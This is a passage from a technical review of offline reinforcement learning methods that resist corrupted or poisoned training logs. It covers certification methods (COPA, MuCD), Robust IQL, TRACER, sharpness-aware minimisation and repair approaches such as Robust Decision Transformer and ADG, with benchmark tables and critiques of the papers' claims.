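Some states have narrow margins even when the policies usually agree. COPA's temporal version therefore adds up the votes over the last W steps. In the paper's worked example, six policies split three to three in the current state, and the tie-breaking rule picks the first action. Changing one policy could reverse that choice, so K is 0. Over the last seven steps, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6, so K rises to 2. A third version picks the window with the largest average margin. Its K is 1, because an attacker can also manipulate the choice of window.

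Pooling votes over time suits only tasks in which the right action changes slowly. The table shows average returns on clean data for policies trained with DQN, a standard Q-learning method, and 50 parts. Highway is a driving simulator and the other two are Atari games.

| Environment | Votes from the current step | Votes from the last four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 10.95 | 11.65 |
| Breakout | 60.25 | 14.95 |
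| Highway | 29.05 | 13.43 |

In Freeway, temporal voting also improved the certificates. In the other two environments, voting on only the current step was often both safer and better.

Certifying the return is harder than certifying single actions, because one changed action can lead to states that the original run never reached. For a given number of changes to the training data, COPA finds every action the vote could produce in a state, follows each one, and repeats this in the next states. The lowest return on any path is the guarantee. An attacker who can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps can produce more than a million paths.

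The search also assumes that the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state. Because the number of paths grows quickly, the experiments stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

### Certificates from noisy training

The multi-level method, MuCD, removes several of these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique developed to protect individuals whose data appear in a training set. During training, the algorithm limits how much each record can contribute to an update and adds random noise. As a result, someone who sees only the trained policy can learn little about any one record, and an attacker who changes a few records cannot shift the distribution of trained policies very far.

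Suppose that two logs differ by at most r changes, and let $M(D)$ be the random policy that results from training on a log D. One version of the condition is that, for every set S of policies,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+\delta .$$

The privacy loss η grows with r, and δ is a small probability. If returns lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected return after training on the clean log, the expected return after poisoning is at least

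$$e^{-\eta}(J-b\delta).$$

With J = 80, b = 100, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 48. To guarantee at least half the clean return, η must be below about 0.69.

To certify an action, MuCD trains 50 policies with different random noise and counts their votes for each action. If δ is negligible, the action is safe if its share of the votes is more than $e^{2\eta}$ times that of any other. A split of 90% to 10% therefore allows an η of up to about 1.1. In practice, the method uses confidence limits for these shares, because the 50 policies are only a sample.

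MuCD can count changed transitions or changed trajectories. The table shows how many changes an action tolerates on average, for DQN policies trained on logs of 2 million transitions. The logs contain 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. COPA splits each log into 50 parts and votes on the current step.

| Game and training | Clean return | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
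| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | not available | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | not available | 6.6 |

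At a similar clean return, MuCD tolerates almost six times as many changed trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. These numbers may not be fully comparable, because an altered trajectory counts as one change under MuCD's definition and two under COPA's.

Both methods reduce performance even without an attack. In Freeway, the return drops by about a fifth. In Breakout, another learning algorithm, C51, fell from 389.3 without noise to 102.7 at the highest noise level.

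At best, the guarantees tolerate corruption in 160 of 2 million transitions, or 0.008%, while the standard corruption test alters 30%. The tolerated share of trajectories is higher, at 58.7 of 976, or 6%. A certificate is a worst-case guarantee, so a policy may well withstand more random noise than its certificate covers.

MuCD guarantees that the return falls by less than 50% when an attacker has poisoned up to 7.17% of the trajectories in Freeway or up to 2.05% in Breakout. The paper gives the corresponding limits for COPA as 0.008% and 0.0075%. Those figures need checking, because a single trajectory is already 0.1% of the Freeway log. MuCD clearly has a wider scope, since it also handles random environments, continuous actions and full-length episodes. With IQL on the HalfCheetah robot, the noise lowered the average clean score from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on its strength.

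The statistical confidence in MuCD's guaranteed returns may be overstated. The method estimates J from 500 test episodes, ten for each of the 50 policies, and subtracts a margin of about 0.087b for sampling error. That margin is valid for 500 independent results, but the ten episodes for each policy share that policy's training noise. If only the 50 policies counted as independent, the margin would be about 0.28b.

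### What counting whole records costs

Theoretical bounds such as R-LSVI's compare the learned policy with a good one, so they limit the total loss, while a certificate limits only the change that poisoning can cause. For example, a policy that gave every patient the same dose regardless of the log would have a perfect certificate but could still be terrible.

Certificates for returns also require test runs in the true environment, which a hospital cannot do on patients. Certificates for actions do not need these runs, and they remain useful if the log is already corrupted. If the clean log differs from the corrupted one by at most K changes, training on the clean log would have led to the same action.

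Both approaches can cover a false record without knowing which field is wrong. This generality increases the worst-case loss less than one might expect, because a loss of order dHc is unavoidable even if the attacker can change only rewards. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a narrower model for technical simplicity, allowing false rewards and next states but assuming that states and actions are correct.

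The main drawback of counting false records is that a slightly wrong record counts as much as an entirely invented one. If a blood pressure cuff reads one point too high every time, c is 100% and none of these guarantees applies, although the harm may be small. Corrupting several fields at once also raises the share of false records, to about 76% when each field is corrupted at a rate of 30%.

Scattered errors affect an even larger share of the data when the unit is a whole trajectory. If chance alters one transition in 1,000, about 63% of trajectories with 1,000 steps contain at least one error. A certificate that tolerates corruption in up to 6% of trajectories then gives no protection. The bound for uncertainty weighting and the robustness theorem for IQL instead add up the sizes of the errors, so they can allow small errors in every record.

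## How do methods meant for every component work?

Robust IQL and TRACER are designed to withstand errors in any field of a log. Both keep IQL's weighted imitation and change how the algorithm learns values.

### Why weighted imitation resists corruption

When Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained IQL's policy to maximise Q instead of imitating recorded actions, its score fell to nearly zero. The same ablation included two versions that kept imitation but changed the value functions. One lowered τ from 0.7 to 0.5, so V became a plain average over the recorded actions. The other dropped V, used r + γQ(s', π(s')) as the target, and weighted each recorded action by the exponential of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)).

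Both versions did worse than ordinary IQL but did not collapse, so expectile regression helps but is not essential. In the version without V, the targets can include actions missing from the log, which Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to avoid. The policy still worked because it imitated recorded actions.

Suppose 100 records of similar patients show a dose of 5 mg and have a weight of 1 each, while one false record shows 50 mg and has a weight of 20. A policy that maximises Q chooses the dose with the highest estimated value, which could be 50 mg or more. A policy trained to imitate the records with a weighted squared error prescribes their weighted mean, 12.5 mg. This is still a bad dose, but the accurate records limit the error.

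### A bound on the damage to IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much corruption can cost IQL. They describe the corruption of record i by two numbers. The first, $\zeta_i$, limits the error in the expected Bellman target:

$$\big|(\mathcal T V)(s_i,a)-(\tilde{\mathcal T}V)(s_i,a)\big|\le\zeta_i\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every value function } V.$$

Here $\mathcal T$ gives the expected target in the true environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal T}$ gives it under the corrupted rewards and next states. The second number, $\zeta_i'$, limits how far the action frequencies in the corrupted log, $\pi_D$, differ from the behaviour policy $\pi_\mu$:

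$$\frac{1}{\zeta_i'}\,\pi_\mu(a\mid s_i)\;\le\;\pi_D(a\mid s_i)\;\le\;\zeta_i'\,\pi_\mu(a\mid s_i)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The cumulative corruption is

$$\zeta=\sum_{i=1}^N\big(2\zeta_i+\ln\zeta_i'\big).$$

The logarithm comes from the form of the policy that IQL imitates. With $V^*$ as the optimal value function, the targets of imitation for clean and corrupted data are

$$\pi_E\propto\pi_\mu\exp\!\big(\beta(\mathcal T V^*-V^*)\big),\qquad \tilde\pi_E\propto\pi_D\exp\!\big(\beta(\tilde{\mathcal T}V^*-V^*)\big).$$

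At β = 1, corruption changes the expression on the right of each ∝ sign by a factor of at most $\zeta_i'e^{\zeta_i}$. The sum that normalises these expressions can change by the same factor, so the probability of a recorded action changes by a factor of at most $(\zeta_i')^2e^{2\zeta_i}$. The proof measures the distance between the two policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of their probability ratio. If an action's share drops from 50% under the behaviour policy to 5% in the corrupted log, $\zeta_i'$ is 10 and adds only 2.3 to ζ, while a drop to 0.05% would add 6.9.

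A standard inequality then converts the divergence into a difference in action probabilities, which introduces a square root. The final bound on the loss in expected return is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\big)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, M measures coverage, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in imitating the clean and corrupted targets. These errors normally shrink as the dataset grows. The corruption term is of order √(ζ/N).

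When β is not 1, the derivation multiplies $\zeta_i$ by β. At β = 0, which is behaviour cloning, false rewards and next states have no effect. At β = 3, the value used in the experiments, they count three times as much as at β = 1. Because β controls how much IQL uses its value estimates, raising it also exposes IQL more to false ones.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal values $V^*$ despite the corruption. False rewards and next states then enter through a single Bellman target, so the proof leaves out the errors that build up through bootstrapping. Those errors probably ruin IQL on Hopper when next states are false. Yang, Zhong and colleagues justify the assumption with a limiting argument, in which the log is infinite, the errors in the targets average zero and τ approaches 1. But their experiments use τ = 0.7, and an attacker has no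 reason to choose errors that average zero.

The coverage assumption is also demanding. The clean data must cover the states and actions that $\pi_E$ visits, and the corrupted log must cover those that $\tilde\pi_E$ visits:

$$d^{\pi_E}(s,a)\le M\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad d^{\tilde\pi_E}(s,a)\le M\,d_D(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Here d with a policy as its superscript is how often that policy visits a pair in the true environment, and μ and $d_D$ are the pair's shares of the clean data and the corrupted log. Randomly altering 30% of the states in a large table leaves about 70% of the records for each true state. By itself, this would raise the M needed in the second condition by a factor of at most 1.4. But $\tilde\pi_E$ also imitates false actions. If it gives a patient 50 mg because of a typing error, the patient may reach a state that appears nowhere in the log,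 and then no finite M satisfies the condition. M can therefore grow with the corruption, and when it does, a small ζ/N does not guarantee a small loss.

The logarithm makes the bound look more tolerant of false states and actions than it is. If an attacker erases every record of an action in some state, $\zeta_i'$ is infinite. With continuous actions it is infinite even for a clean log, because almost every action has a frequency of zero in a finite log. When the standard test alters a state or action, it also keeps the original reward and next state. These no longer match the recorded state and action, so the record adds to $\zeta_i$ too, with no logarithm to reduce its effect.

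Small errors in next states can also count as large ones, because the definition covers every possible $V$, including functions that jump between nearly identical states. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly wrong next state therefore counts as much as a completely wrong one. So the theorem allows small errors in every record's reward, but not in every record's next state. Restricting the definition to $V^*$ would fix this, since the proof uses no other value function.

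With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an error bound of 100 or more is useless. The corruption term in the bound is 20,000√(Mζ/N). Since M is at least 1, this term is below 100 only if ζ/N is less than 1 in 40,000. Reversing a reward of 1 adds 4 to ζ, so one reversed reward per 160,000 records is enough to make the bound useless. In the experiments, IQL still scored 57.8 with 30% of its rewards reversed.

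Yang, Zhong and colleagues point out that their √(ζ/N) rate matches the √c rate of Zhang and colleagues without requiring robust regression. But Zhang and colleagues had to bound the errors in the values, while the IQL theorem assumes there are none. The theorem also gives no bound for policies that maximise Q, so it cannot show that imitation is safer, and the ablation is better evidence for that.

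### Putting Robust IQL together

Robust IQL (RIQL) adds three components to IQL: normalised states, the Huber loss, and a quantile of several Q functions in place of the minimum of two. Normalisation happens once, before training. Each training step then draws 256 records and makes three updates:

1. V moves towards the τ-expectile of $Q_\alpha$, the chosen quantile of the K estimates.
2. Each of the K Q functions moves separately towards r + γV(s') under the Huber loss.
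3. The policy imitates the recorded actions, with each action weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q_\alpha-V))$.

The main experiments use a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action, so the imitation loss is a weighted squared error:

$$L_\pi=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\beta(Q_\alpha(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\|a-\pi(s)\|^2\Big].$$

IQL's official code uses a Gaussian policy, which generally did worse on corrupted data than a deterministic one. Robust IQL worked with either type. Its Gaussian version was more stable and needed less tuning, but its deterministic version scored better on average at higher corruption rates.

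The quantile helps mainly when states or actions are false, and the Huber loss helps mainly when rewards or next states are false. Normalisation helps with all four.

The table gives mean scores over the three walking robots, with one field corrupted at a time at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1.

| Corrupted field | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
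| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Mean | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

Robust IQL improves the results in every row, but much of its total gain comes from data with false next states: 59% under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. Its learning curves were much steadier than those of methods that improved at first and then collapsed.

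Part of Robust IQL's lead over IQL may be unrelated to corruption. Robust IQL loses 17.0% of its clean-data score under random corruption and 22.0% under adversarial corruption, while IQL loses 31.2% and 46.0%. These percentages imply a clean score of about 72 for Robust IQL and slightly more than 60 for IQL, so Robust IQL would lead by roughly ten points even on clean data.

Robust IQL also outperforms IQL on other logs. On the medium-expert logs with random corruption, Robust IQL averages 95.3 and IQL 81.5. On the four Ant Maze tasks, the averages are 34.5 and 19.4. With false rewards in Ant Maze, Robust IQL scores about 33 and IQL 5.6, but with false actions Robust IQL has no advantage (47.8 versus 49.0).

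The method fails under large adversarial changes to actions. On Walker2d and Hopper, doubling the corruption scale from 1 to 2 lowers its mean score with attacked actions from 64.9 to 15.9, about the same as EDAC's 16.3. The method imitates the recorded actions, and none of its three components corrects them.

Robust IQL is cheap to run. A thousand training steps on Hopper took 9.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for IQL and 22.8 for CQL.

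### TRACER learns a distribution of returns

Yang, Wang and colleagues treat corruption in any field as a source of uncertainty about action values. Their method, TRACER, therefore learns a distribution of possible returns for each record instead of only the mean, Q(s, a).

A network represents the distribution of returns by its quantiles. For a number u between 0 and 1, it outputs $D^u(s,a,r)$, the value that the return falls below with probability u. For example, if $D^{0.1}$ is 4 and $D^{0.9}$ is 16, 80% of returns lie between 4 and 16. TRACER draws 32 values of u per record and combines the outputs into an estimate of Q. It trains five such networks.

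A second network, Z, represents the distribution of state values in the same way. The difference between target and estimate is

$$\delta=r+\gamma Z^{u'}(s')-D^u(s,a,r),$$

and the loss is $|u-\mathbf 1(\delta<0)|$ times the Huber loss of δ. At u = 0.9, targets above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, which pushes the estimate up towards the 90th percentile.

The next step treats the return as unknown and uses variational Bayesian inference to approximate its distribution given the recorded states, actions and rewards. Three more networks predict the state, the action and the reward, each from a sampled return and other parts of the record. The action network, for example, takes the return, the state, the reward and the next state as inputs.

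Two losses connect these predictions to the return distribution. The first makes each prediction match the recorded entry. The second replaces the recorded entry with a sampled prediction and penalises any change in the return distribution:

$$\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(\hat s,a,r)\big)+\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(s,\hat a,r)\big)+\ell\big(D(s,a,r),D_\theta(s,a,\hat r)\big).$$

If a nurse typed 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the action network may predict about 5 mg from the rest of the record. The second loss then brings the return estimates for the two doses closer together, which reduces the influence of the typing error. But if the patient actually received 50 mg and was harmed, the same loss could hide part of that harm.

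The method does not predict next states, because including them would require a network with much longer inputs, but they affect the return distribution through Z(s') in the target. The method also follows Bayesian inference fairly loosely. Yang, Wang and colleagues cannot compute the divergence that the theory requires, so they swap its two distributions and then replace squared errors with the Huber loss.

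### Using entropy to reduce weights

TRACER uses the spread of the return distribution as a sign of corruption. It measures the spread by entropy,

$$H=-\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx,$$

where p is the density of the return. It multiplies the inference losses for each record by 1/exp(H). If returns are spread evenly over a range of width w, then H = ln w and the weight is 1/w, so a record with a range of 20 gets half the weight of one with a range of 10. By the paper's description, the weight does not apply to the temporal-difference loss or the imitation loss. A false next state therefore still enters the Bellman target with full weight, and only the Huber loss limits its effect there.

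The entropy formula printed in the paper behaves differently from this definition. To estimate the density between two neighbouring quantiles, one should divide the difference in probability by the difference in value. The printed formula uses the difference in probability alone. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, it gives

$$H\approx\frac{\ln 32}{32}\,(D_{\max}-D_{\min})\approx 0.11\,(D_{\max}-D_{\min}),$$

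which TRACER then divides by the mean return in the batch. If that mean is 100, ranges of 10 and 20 lead to weights of 0.99 and 0.98. Unless the code departs from the formula, the weights barely distinguish between records until the range is several times the mean.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether corrupted records have higher entropy. Every 50 epochs, they drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, and counted how often the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The share fluctuated but rose during training, and corrupted records tended to have higher entropy even when TRACER did not use the weights. Using the weights also improved the final scores.

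Comparing the averages of 32 records is much easier than identifying a single corrupted one. Suppose entropy is normally distributed and averages a quarter of a standard deviation higher in corrupted records than in clean ones. The corrupted half of a batch would then have the higher average 84% of the time, but a single corrupted record would exceed a single clean one only 57% of the time. The test shows a real difference between the two groups, but TRACER has to weight individual records.

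Entropy can also be high for accurate records. As with the Huber loss, this matters little in deterministic simulators. But the correct distribution for a risky treatment is wide, so TRACER would give its records less weight even when they are accurate.

### What TRACER adds to the scores

When one field is corrupted at a time, TRACER averages 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, compared with 60.0 and 56.2 for Robust IQL. TRACER has the highest score in 7 of 12 cases under each type, though it ties with Robust IQL in one of the adversarial cases.

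Most of TRACER's gain over Robust IQL comes from corrupted states, where it scores 3.8 points higher under random corruption and 4.9 higher under adversarial corruption. With corrupted next states, it does slightly worse than Robust IQL, by 1.1 and 0.3 points respectively. Under adversarial corruption, 60% of TRACER's total lead comes from one case, corrupted states on Hopper. The comparison also omits Decision Transformer, which averages 51.1 with randomly corrupted states, well above TRACER's 43.2.

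Leads of one or two points are small compared with the differences between experiments. Yang, Wang and colleagues report the same scores for Robust IQL as Yang, Zhong and colleagues, but their average for UWMSG under random corruption is 27.5, compared with 34.0 in the earlier paper. The evidence for TRACER with only one field corrupted is therefore weak. Its results are stronger when fields are corrupted simultaneously. In an ablation on Walker2d under simultaneous corruption, TRACER did better than a version of Robust IQL that learned return distributions without the inference step.

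TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per thousand training steps, about twice as long as Robust IQL. The corruption term in its robustness theorem also scales like √(ζ/N) when corruption is small. However, the proof relies on the imitation step that TRACER shares with IQL, so it does not support the inference step or the entropy weights.

### Training for flatter minima

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* keeps the losses of IQL and Robust IQL and changes only the optimiser. The idea is that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's parameters raises the loss steeply.

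Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces each update with two steps. It first computes the gradient g at the current parameters ψ and moves uphill to

$$\psi'=\psi+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

It then computes the gradient at ψ' and applies it to the original ψ. The radius ρ sets the size of the first step. If the loss near a minimum is ½kx², where x is the distance from the minimum, a step of 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 when k = 100 but only by 0.005 when k = 1. SAM therefore favours the flatter minimum.

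In an ablation on HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, SAM helped most when applied only to V, raising Robust IQL's average over the tested values of ρ from 26.0 to 29.0. Applying it only to the policy or only to the Q functions made the results worse. The main experiments therefore use it only for V.

The table averages scores over three robots and two kinds of corruption. One kind affects only states, and the other affects states, actions and rewards.

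| Algorithm and corruption | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 34.5 | 44.4 |
| Robust IQL, random | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| IQL, adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL, adversarial | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SAM raised IQL's score in all 12 cases, but nearly half of the gain under attack came from one Hopper case, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a spread of ±27.9. Robust IQL's score fell in 4 of its 12 cases, with the largest drop from 60.4 to 49.8, although the paper claims consistent improvements for both algorithms. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the experimenters chose ρ separately for each algorithm, robot and type of corruption. No test covers false next states.

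The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains. The paper plots how the return on HalfCheetah changes as the parameters move away from their trained values, and the surface is smoother with SAM. But the plot shows the policy's return rather than the loss of V, and it does not show that corruption made the surface sharp. The main tables also omit results on clean data, where SAM might help just as much.

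The same experiments are a useful check on Robust IQL because they reuse its code and settings. With random false states, Robust IQL's mean score was 33.5, down from the original 39.4 and slightly below IQL's 34.7. Under attack, it still clearly led IQL, 43.2 to 31.1.

### Robust losses in the policy step

*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) uses "corruption" to mean poor decisions in the log, not altered records. An action counts as poor if its advantage is below a chosen threshold, even if the log records it and its outcome accurately. The method's scores on suboptimal logs are therefore not evidence that it can handle false entries.

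Its analysis is still relevant, because it concerns the squared error in the policy step, which Robust IQL leaves unchanged. Let p be the share of poor actions, w the imitation weight and $\mu^+$ the action that a policy would learn from good records alone. Hu shows that poor actions shift the learned action by at most

$$\frac{p\;\mathbb E_{\text{poor}}\big[w\,|a-\mu^+|\big]}{\mathbb E[w]}.$$

Suppose that 90% of records show a dose of 5 mg and 10% show 50 mg. With equal weights, the policy learns 9.5 mg, a shift of 4.5 mg. If the 50 mg dose really was given and turned out badly, its advantage might be −1. At β = 3, its weight would be 0.05 and the shift would be only about 0.25 mg.

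A typing error keeps its weight. The record pairs 50 mg with the outcome of 5 mg, so its advantage looks normal and the shift remains close to 4.5 mg. Hu replaces the squared error with losses that give distant actions less influence, such as absolute error or the Huber loss. These losses might therefore be more useful against false actions than against the poor decisions they were meant for.

The method's other component samples records with high estimated advantages more often, to filter out poor decisions. But a false state or reward can make an ordinary action look unusually good, so this component could make the policy train more often on corrupted records.

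## Can corrupted data be repaired instead of down-weighted?

Robust IQL and TRACER leave corrupted entries in the log and limit their influence. A repair method replaces them with estimates of the true values, so the records can contribute fully to training. It has to infer these values from the rest of the log, and the best evidence is usually what happened just before and after the corrupted entry. Repair methods therefore work with whole trajectories instead of separate transitions.

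### Learning from sequences

The Decision Transformer learns from trajectories without any value function. It uses the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the trajectory:

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1} r_{t'}.$$

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, learns to predict each recorded action from the current return-to-go and state and the preceding steps. To use the policy, the user specifies a high return, and the network produces actions that accompanied such returns in the log.

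Without Bellman targets, the algorithm does not evaluate V at false states, such as impossible postures, so it cannot pass the resulting errors back to earlier steps. A false state is just one wrong input among many. False actions still do direct harm because the network learns to predict them.

False rewards still matter because each one changes the return-to-go at every earlier step. Suppose a robot earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, and the random recipe corrupts 30% of the rewards. The recorded return at the start averages 2,100 instead of 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 300, so it still separates good trajectories from bad ones. Ten steps before the end, the true return-to-go is 30, but the recorded one averages 21 with a standard deviation of 30, so it is mostly noise. The user must also choose a target return, and the recorded returns are a misleading guide because corruption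 lowers them on average.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that without Bellman targets, sequence models may struggle to join good steps from different trajectories, which IQL can do. This limitation may help explain why the Decision Transformer scored 0.0 on the corrupted Ant Maze logs.

### What the storage format allows

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, corrupt three fields instead of four because a stored trajectory has no separate copy of the next state to alter. When they split a corrupted trajectory into transitions for Q-learning methods, each false state appears twice, as s' in one record and as s in the next, so at a corruption rate c of 0.3, about 51% of transitions contain at least one false state.

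Xu and colleagues say this is why UWMSG and Robust IQL were so sensitive to false states in their tests. On the full walking-robot logs, Robust IQL scored 22.7 with random false states, compared with 39.4 in the original test, where only s was false. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since Xu and colleagues trained it for 1 million steps instead of 3 million.

A log that stores transitions separately and in order has two copies of nearly every state, s' in one record and s in the next. If the copies differ, at least one is false. If they agree, both are almost certainly correct, because continuous noise almost never produces the same wrong value twice. If noise alters each copy independently with a probability of 30%, both are correct 49% of the time, and exactly one is false in 82% of the cases where they differ. A mismatch does not show which copy is false, but comparing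 both with the neighbouring steps may help.

If only the current state s is corrupted, as in one of the standard test's main cases, copying the next state s' from the preceding record restores every state except the first of each episode. The Hopper medium-replay log has 402,000 transitions in 2,041 trajectories, so only about 0.5% of its states lack a second copy. A few lines of code could therefore undo almost all of the corruption that was hardest for Robust IQL. Robust IQL, UWMSG and TRACER treat transitions as separate records and do not use this repair. Their scores with corrupted s or s' are most relevant to logs whose order has been lost.

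The check only finds errors that arose after the log stored the two copies. A faulty blood pressure cuff puts the same wrong reading in both fields, and an attacker can change both copies in the same way. Trajectory storage models these cases better, and a detector has to test whether a reading fits the ones around it.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues' method, Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), predicts rewards as well as actions and adds three defences.

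The first, embedding dropout, addresses false inputs. The network converts each return, state and action into a vector of features, and during training the method randomly sets some features to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one. Dropping whole states or individual sensor readings worked less well when states were false, because a corrupted trajectory has less redundant information. RDT drops 10% or 20% of the features, and rates of 50% or more can reduce performance.

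The second defence, Gaussian weighted learning, reduces the weight of records that the network predicts badly. If δ is the distance between the predicted and recorded action, the weight is

$$w=e^{-\beta\delta^2}.$$

At β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.018. A record's influence on the network is proportional to wδ, so the record with the larger error has less than a tenth of the other's influence. Under the Huber loss, a larger error never has less influence than a smaller one. RDT uses the same weighting for reward predictions.

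The third defence, iterative data correction, is the actual repair. RDT keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction errors and computes

$$z=\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If z exceeds a threshold, the method permanently replaces the recorded action with the network's prediction. It corrects rewards in the same way and then recalculates the returns-to-go. Corrections begin at epoch 50 of 100, because the network often flags accurate entries early in training. By epoch 50, 80% to 90% of the actions it flagged were corrupted.

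The paper gives the threshold as ζσ, with ζ around 5 or 6, although z is already divided by σ and the usual rule would be z > ζ. That rule could flag at most 1/(1 + ζ²) of the entries in one pass, or 2.7% at ζ = 6, because no distribution can have a larger share of its values that far above its mean. Repairing a log with 30% false actions would therefore take many passes, each lowering σ. Anyone reusing the settings should check which rule the code applies.

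RDT does not repair states. When Xu and colleagues tried it, performance dropped, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting how the environment behaves. In Kitchen, a state has 60 dimensions, compared with 9 for an action. They also used action correction only when actions were corrupted and reward correction only when rewards were, but a user who suspects corruption without knowing where it is would not know which to choose.

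### Results with small logs

The main tests use small datasets: 10% of the trajectories for MuJoCo's three simulated walking robots, 1% for the Adroit robot hand, and the full Kitchen datasets, the smallest of which has 3,680 transitions. Each test corrupts states, actions or rewards at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1, and the table gives the mean score over the three types of corruption.

| Tasks and corruption | Behaviour cloning | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
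|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, random | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| MuJoCo, adversarial | 8.3 | 12.1 | 20.2 | 25.7 |
| Kitchen, random | 25.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 47.3 |
| Kitchen, adversarial | 22.0 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 46.4 |
| Adroit, random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 |
| Adroit, adversarial | 46.1 | 46.8 | 74.6 | 90.7 |

RDT has the highest mean in every row. Its largest gain over the Decision Transformer comes with adversarial actions, where the mean over all nine tasks rises from 22.1 to 45.3.

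Repair may not account for most of this improvement. In the ablations, each of the three defences helped when added on its own, but Gaussian weighting generally helped most, especially with false rewards. No single defence matched the full method. Predicting rewards without the defences helped with false states and actions but hurt when the rewards were false. These results support combining repair with down-weighting more than replacing one with the other.

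The advantage over Q-learning also depends on the size of the log. On the full MuJoCo logs, RDT averaged 53.3, the Decision Transformer 48.9 and Robust IQL 47.0. Robust IQL scored slightly higher than RDT when actions or rewards were false. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Robust IQL may need longer training on full logs. Its original scores were more than 10 points higher than RDT's with both random false actions, where RDT scored 54.0, and random false rewards, where RDT scored 59.0.

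Another experiment trained policies on logs with random errors in states, actions and rewards, then disturbed their observations at deployment with random noise or an attack. RDT stayed stable even at the largest disturbance scale, 0.5, while the Decision Transformer and Robust IQL lost much of their performance. RORL, which assumes clean training data, failed. The attack was fairly weak, however. At each step it tried 50 random observations and kept the one that most changed the action of a separately trained IQL policy, so it did not target RDT itself.

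### Training a diffusion model on a partly corrupted log

*ADG* (Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery) repairs states as well as actions and rewards before policy training begins. It works on windows of 11 consecutive steps. Like DMBP, it uses diffusion models, but it does not need a clean log.

To avoid learning the false entries, ADG covers them with much larger noise. At noise level k, it multiplies a window by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}$ and adds normal noise with a variance of $1-\bar\alpha_k$, as DMBP does, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls towards 0 as k rises. The first network, the detector, trains only at levels from $k_a=30$ to 100. If the corruption in a reading has variance ι², it raises the noise variance at level k by a factor of

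$$f=1+\frac{\iota^2\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}.$$

The standard random corruption has a variance one third of the reading's own variance. At $\bar\alpha_k=0.9$, f is 4, meaning false readings have 4 times the noise variance of accurate ones. At $\bar\alpha_k=0.5$, f falls to 1.33, so the two kinds of reading look similar and the network can learn from both without learning much of the corruption.

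The detector must still learn what clean data look like without labels showing which windows are clean. ADG adapts an earlier result for data that all contain the same amount of noise. Given a heavily noised window, the best guess of its less noisy version at level $k_a$ is a fixed combination of that window and the expected total noise added to the clean original. Training the network to reconstruct the less noisy version therefore also teaches it to estimate the total noise.

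The proof shows that there is always a $k_a$ that makes the clean and corrupted distributions as similar as desired. But it assumes that training works once they are similar enough. It also treats the corruption as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, so it does not cover a blood pressure cuff that always reads 10 points too low.

### Finding and replacing false entries

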